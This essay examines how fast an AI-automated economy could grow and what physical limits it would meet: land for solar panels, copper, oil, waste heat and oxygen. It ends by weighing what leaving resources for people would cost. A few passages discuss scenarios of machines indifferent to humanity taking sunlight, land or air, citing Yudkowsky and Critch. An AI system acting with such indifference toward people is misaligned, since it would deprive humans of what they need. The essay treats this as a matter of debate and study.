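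Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that, in factories running as hard as they would in a national emergency, $100 worth of machinery would produce $59 worth of new machinery a year after replacing whatever wears out. The estimate allows for poorer ores, cleaner power and construction delays. If owners reinvested all of this new output, the stock of machinery would double in about 14 months (ln 2 / 0.59 ≈ 1.2 years). If the machines never stopped, it would double in about nine months. If they ran at the emergency pace and owners reinvested only half of the new output, it would double in about 28 months.

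Making robots more expensive hardly changes these results, because factories and power plants account for most of the cost. Binder also assumes no new inventions beyond the AI and robots. Today's economy grows more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would stand empty.

The switch would take several years, since today's economy makes too little machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder finds that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and about two years the second time. His model does not let people's consumption fall below today's level. A planner could enforce that rule, but investors in a market would have no reason to follow it. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods to rise at first.

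High prices could therefore leave people unable to afford goods long before industry ran out of any resource. A shortage of memory chips has already priced many buyers out of cheap phones, and similar shortages could follow in trucks, steel and building work.

### Reasons to doubt such fast growth

Binder's tables describe what existing industries buy, so they can miss a part that hardly anyone makes yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that a shortage of high-precision gears currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That limit is 30 times current production, but in Binder's model more than 20 million robots are at work after about four years. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. Total robot production now doubles about every three years.

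Some readers of Binder's first post suspected that advanced chip factories would be a tighter bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that higher spending can make up for long delays. The memory shortage is a reason for caution about the second claim, since enormous profits have not ended it quickly.

Another reader again raised the problem of an economy without customers, asking who would buy a car every other day. A commenter answered that arms races and ideological projects could create demand with no natural limit.

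Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI automation could cause such growth, including regulation and shortages of land, energy and capital, and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think regulation could prevent it, but only if countries maintained a worldwide agreement for a long time.

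They also complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits allow. For example, the blog post *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that tightening thermodynamic limits rule out an economic explosion. An economy could double several times before reaching such a limit, even though physics rules out endless growth.

The weakness of economic models is that nobody has tested them at anything like these growth rates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes Erdil and Besiroglu's review as a useful thought experiment with limited methods. In a post sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo similarly writes that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables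 leave out permits, strikes, wars and voters, all of which affect how long it takes to build a power plant.

### From data centers to 100 times today's energy

Data centers' 485 terawatt-hours a year is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. The world uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20,000 gigawatts, which is some 360 times as much. Getting from one to the other takes between eight and nine doublings:

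log₂(20,000 / 55) ≈ 8.5, and 8.5 × 2.5 years ≈ 21 years.

This calculation applies the growth rate of hypothetical factories to today's data centers, which cannot build anything, so it is not a forecast. At data centers' 2025 growth rate of 17% a year, the same growth would take about 38 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, expect AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world by about 2050. They start from a 1.5% share in 2024, which covers all data centers and not just AI, and assume growth of 15% a year. Their date is about right if all other use stays flat. If other use keeps growing at 2.9% a year, the recent rate they give for electricity, AI's use would catch up around 2059.

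An economy that used 100 times as much energy as today's would need 2,000 terawatts. Starting from the whole present economy, reaching that size would take between six and seven more doublings, or about 17 years if each took 2.5 years. Several planetary limits begin to matter at that size.

### Sunlight, land and copper

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use today. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly 9,000 times the power people use.

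But the calculation in their footnote assumes 500 watts of sunlight per square meter and panels that turn all of it into useful power. A sunny place averages about 200 watts over day and night, and a good panel converts about a fifth of that, or 40 watts per square meter. Existing solar farms produce even less per square meter of land because they leave gaps between the rows. The solar farms in Texas and Nevada described earlier would average about 8 watts.

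| Assumption | Average power (watts per square meter) | Area for 2,000 terawatts (million square kilometers) | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote | 500 | 4 | 3% |
| Panels covering all the ground and converting a fifth of the sunlight | 40 | 50 | 34% |
| Solar farms like today's | 8 | 250 | 168% |

In the middle case, panels would cover about 14% of the oceans, an area slightly larger than all the world's farmland (including pasture) and three times the area of all cropland. The claim about deserts is wrong even under the footnote's own assumptions. Deserts, including icy ones, cover roughly 50 million square kilometers, and 2% of that would supply only 25 times today's energy. With realistic panels, it would supply twice today's energy.

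These areas may be too large, because electricity can often do the same work as two or three times as much energy in fuel. If an all-electric industry needed only 800 terawatts to do 100 times as much work, its panels would cover 20 million square kilometers. They could fit on the world's barren land, which covers about 28 million square kilometers outside the ice sheets. After one more doubling, which might take only a year or two, they would have to spread out to sea, where platforms cost more, or onto forests and farmland.

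Copper could run short first. The footnote gives a requirement of 20 billion tonnes, based on an assumed 5.5 tonnes per megawatt of solar capacity. That is three times its estimate of all the copper in known and undiscovered deposits. But panels produce only about a fifth of their capacity on average, so generating an average of 2,000 terawatts would actually take about 55 billion tonnes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that ordinary rock contains far more copper, at an average concentration of 0.006%. Mining it looks impractical on Binder's figures, because below about 0.1% the metal is locked inside the crystals of other minerals and takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. Using less copper is a better answer, since aluminum can replace it in most wiring and makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust.

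*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* by Binder also sketches a very light solar system, with panels about as thin as the plastic sheeting farmers spread on fields. Building 2,000 terawatts of it would take only about 1.8 billion tonnes of copper. Binder estimates that the panels and the factories behind them could produce the energy needed to copy themselves in ten days to a month. This is a limit on how fast energy supply could grow, and the whole economy could grow more slowly, because the design relies on solar cells and batteries that nobody makes at scale and making robots or chips could take much longer.

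Oil would run out sooner than sunlight or metal. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the size of today's with current methods would use up most of the remaining oil. There is enough coal for much more growth, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, 2,000 terawatts comes to

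2,000 × 10¹² watts / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters ≈ 3.9 watts per square meter.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about the same amount of heat, which would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. Heat from energy use stops when the machines stop, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Today's energy use adds only 0.04 watts per square meter, including about 0.0001 from data centers. At today's scale, the carbon dioxide from data centers' power plants warms the planet far more than the heat from the computing itself, though *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) is right that computing produces heat in proportion to its scale.

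Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They start with the heat the Earth absorbs from the sun, about 6,050 times human energy use. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so an Earth at 373 kelvin (100°C) would have to shed far more heat than it does now. With energy use growing at a rate *r*,

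years to boiling = ln[6,050 × ((373 / *T*)⁴ − 1)] / *r*,

where *T* is the starting temperature. At 15% a year they get 67 years. That result implies a starting temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18°C, which is how warm the Earth appears from space. The surface averages about 288 kelvin because the atmosphere traps heat. Using that figure brings the date forward to 62 years.

The calculation also assumes that all the world's energy use grows as fast as that of data centers. If only data centers grew that fast, they would need another 39 years to reach today's total energy use. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before it reached boiling. If all energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would have the same warming effect as a doubling of carbon dioxide after about 31 years.

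The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, whereas a solar panel mostly captures light that would have warmed the ground anyway. Suppose 200 watts of sunlight falls on a square meter of bright sand, which reflects 35% of it and absorbs 130 watts. A dark panel in the same place reflects 10% and absorbs 180 watts. It converts 40 of those to electricity, which turns into heat where it is used, so the planet gains as much as 50 watts of extra heat. On the ocean, which reflects about 6% of the light, the same panel would add none.

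A nuclear plant converts about a third of its heat into electricity, so supplying the same 40 watts would add 120 watts of heat. Solar power is therefore much better than nuclear for a very large industry, especially over dark surfaces. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) calls carbon-free energy only a temporary remedy, because further growth would still heat the atmosphere. This is true of fusion but much less so of solar panels at sea. The area available for panels would limit solar power instead.

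### Could industry use up the oxygen?

In his production web scenario, Critch gives atmospheric oxygen as an example of something machines might destroy because they don't need it. Burning fuel is the obvious way to do that. Nachtrieb and Smith list coal, oil and gas resources that contain about 639,000 exajoules, or roughly 1,000 years of the world's current energy use. Burning fuel consumes about one kilogram of oxygen for every 13 million joules released, so burning all of it would take about 49 trillion tonnes of oxygen, or about 4% of the roughly 1,200 trillion tonnes in the atmosphere.

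Oxygen's share of the air would fall from 20.9% to about 20.1%. A person at sea level would then get about as much oxygen as someone on a hill 350 meters high does now. But the fires would release nearly 59,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 50 times the remaining carbon budget for 2°C. Industry would wreck the climate long before anyone had trouble breathing for lack of oxygen. The loss of oxygen is the least plausible of the losses in Critch's story, unless some future industry took oxygen out of the air on a vast scale without burning fuel.

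### What providing for people would cost

A larger economy could look after everyone with a smaller share of its output. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman says an automated economy could, for example, provide every child with a robot nanny that is on duty day and night and able to give excellent medical care. Human workers could never supply that, because there aren't enough of them.

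The table gives rough energy requirements for 8.3 billion people. It assumes that a robot draws 1 kilowatt, as in Binder's model, and that energy use rises in proportion to living standards. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

| What people receive | Power needed (terawatts) | Share of today's energy use | Share of 2,000 terawatts |
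|---|---|---|---|
| The energy in their food | 0.8 | 4% | 0.04% |
| Robot nannies for 2 billion children | 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Today's average standard of living | 20 | 100% | 1% |
| A wealthy American's standard of living | more than 200 | more than 1,000% | more than 10% |

Supplying everyone with today's average energy use would take only 1% of the larger economy's energy. This supports the argument that providing for people would take a small share of its resources, but energy is the easiest resource to share. Farms and pastures occupy about a third of all land, because crops capture very little of the sunlight that falls on them. If industry on Earth wanted that land for solar panels, leaving it to farmers would reduce industry's potential output by far more than 1%. Keeping the planet cool would too, and might mean giving up most further growth on Earth.

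Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take a tiny share of industry's energy only if industry could use the rest of the solar system. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light, so a machine civilization that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would give up only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts this figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, but argues that it does not make people safe. He points out that the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not give a stranger $77, about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune, just because he could easily afford it.

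Yudkowsky is right that a sacrifice being small is no reason to make it. But his conclusion applies to AI systems that don't care about people at all. *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the same essay on another site, states this condition. If the machines or their owners cared about humanity even slightly, such a small sacrifice could easily be worth making. The comparison also assumes that the sunlight already belongs to the machines. Arnault may refuse to give a stranger $77, but he doesn't take $77 from the stranger either, because the law forbids it and courts can enforce the law against billionaires. People would be asking the machines to leave them something they already had. Whether that helped would depend on whether anyone could still enforce their claim.

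Competition could make even well-meaning owners less generous in the early years. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and leaves the rest for its people. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. Critch feared this kind of pressure. But if a country only keeps its people at today's standard of living, the share of output it gives up shrinks every year, so most of the sacrifice comes at the start.

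### Moving industry into space

Moving industry into space would remove most of these limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar farms capturing 0.1% of the sun's output, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would supply more than a billion times today's energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith also conclude that long-term growth requires collecting sunlight beyond the Earth. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved into space.

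Today's space industry is far from this. Satellites are built on Earth, and nobody mines ore or smelts metal in space on an industrial scale. The International Space Station's solar panels produce roughly 100 kilowatts, about a thousandth of what a 100-megawatt data center needs. Cooling is also harder in a vacuum, because no air or water carries heat away. At 60°C, a flat panel radiates about 700 watts per square meter from each side, so a 100-megawatt data center in orbit would need at least 70,000 square meters of cooling panels, about the area of ten soccer fields.

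Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down would heat the planet much as fusion does, because it would bring in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth. To avoid this heating, the factories and computers themselves would have to move off Earth.

The first mines and factories in space would need rockets, metal and energy from Earth, so moving industry there would at first increase demand here. An industry that doubled every year or two could cover a large part of the land, or overheat the planet, while most of its machines were still on Earth. During those years, industry would have to give up a large part of its growth, rather than a few billionths of its income, to leave people their farmland and a tolerable climate.
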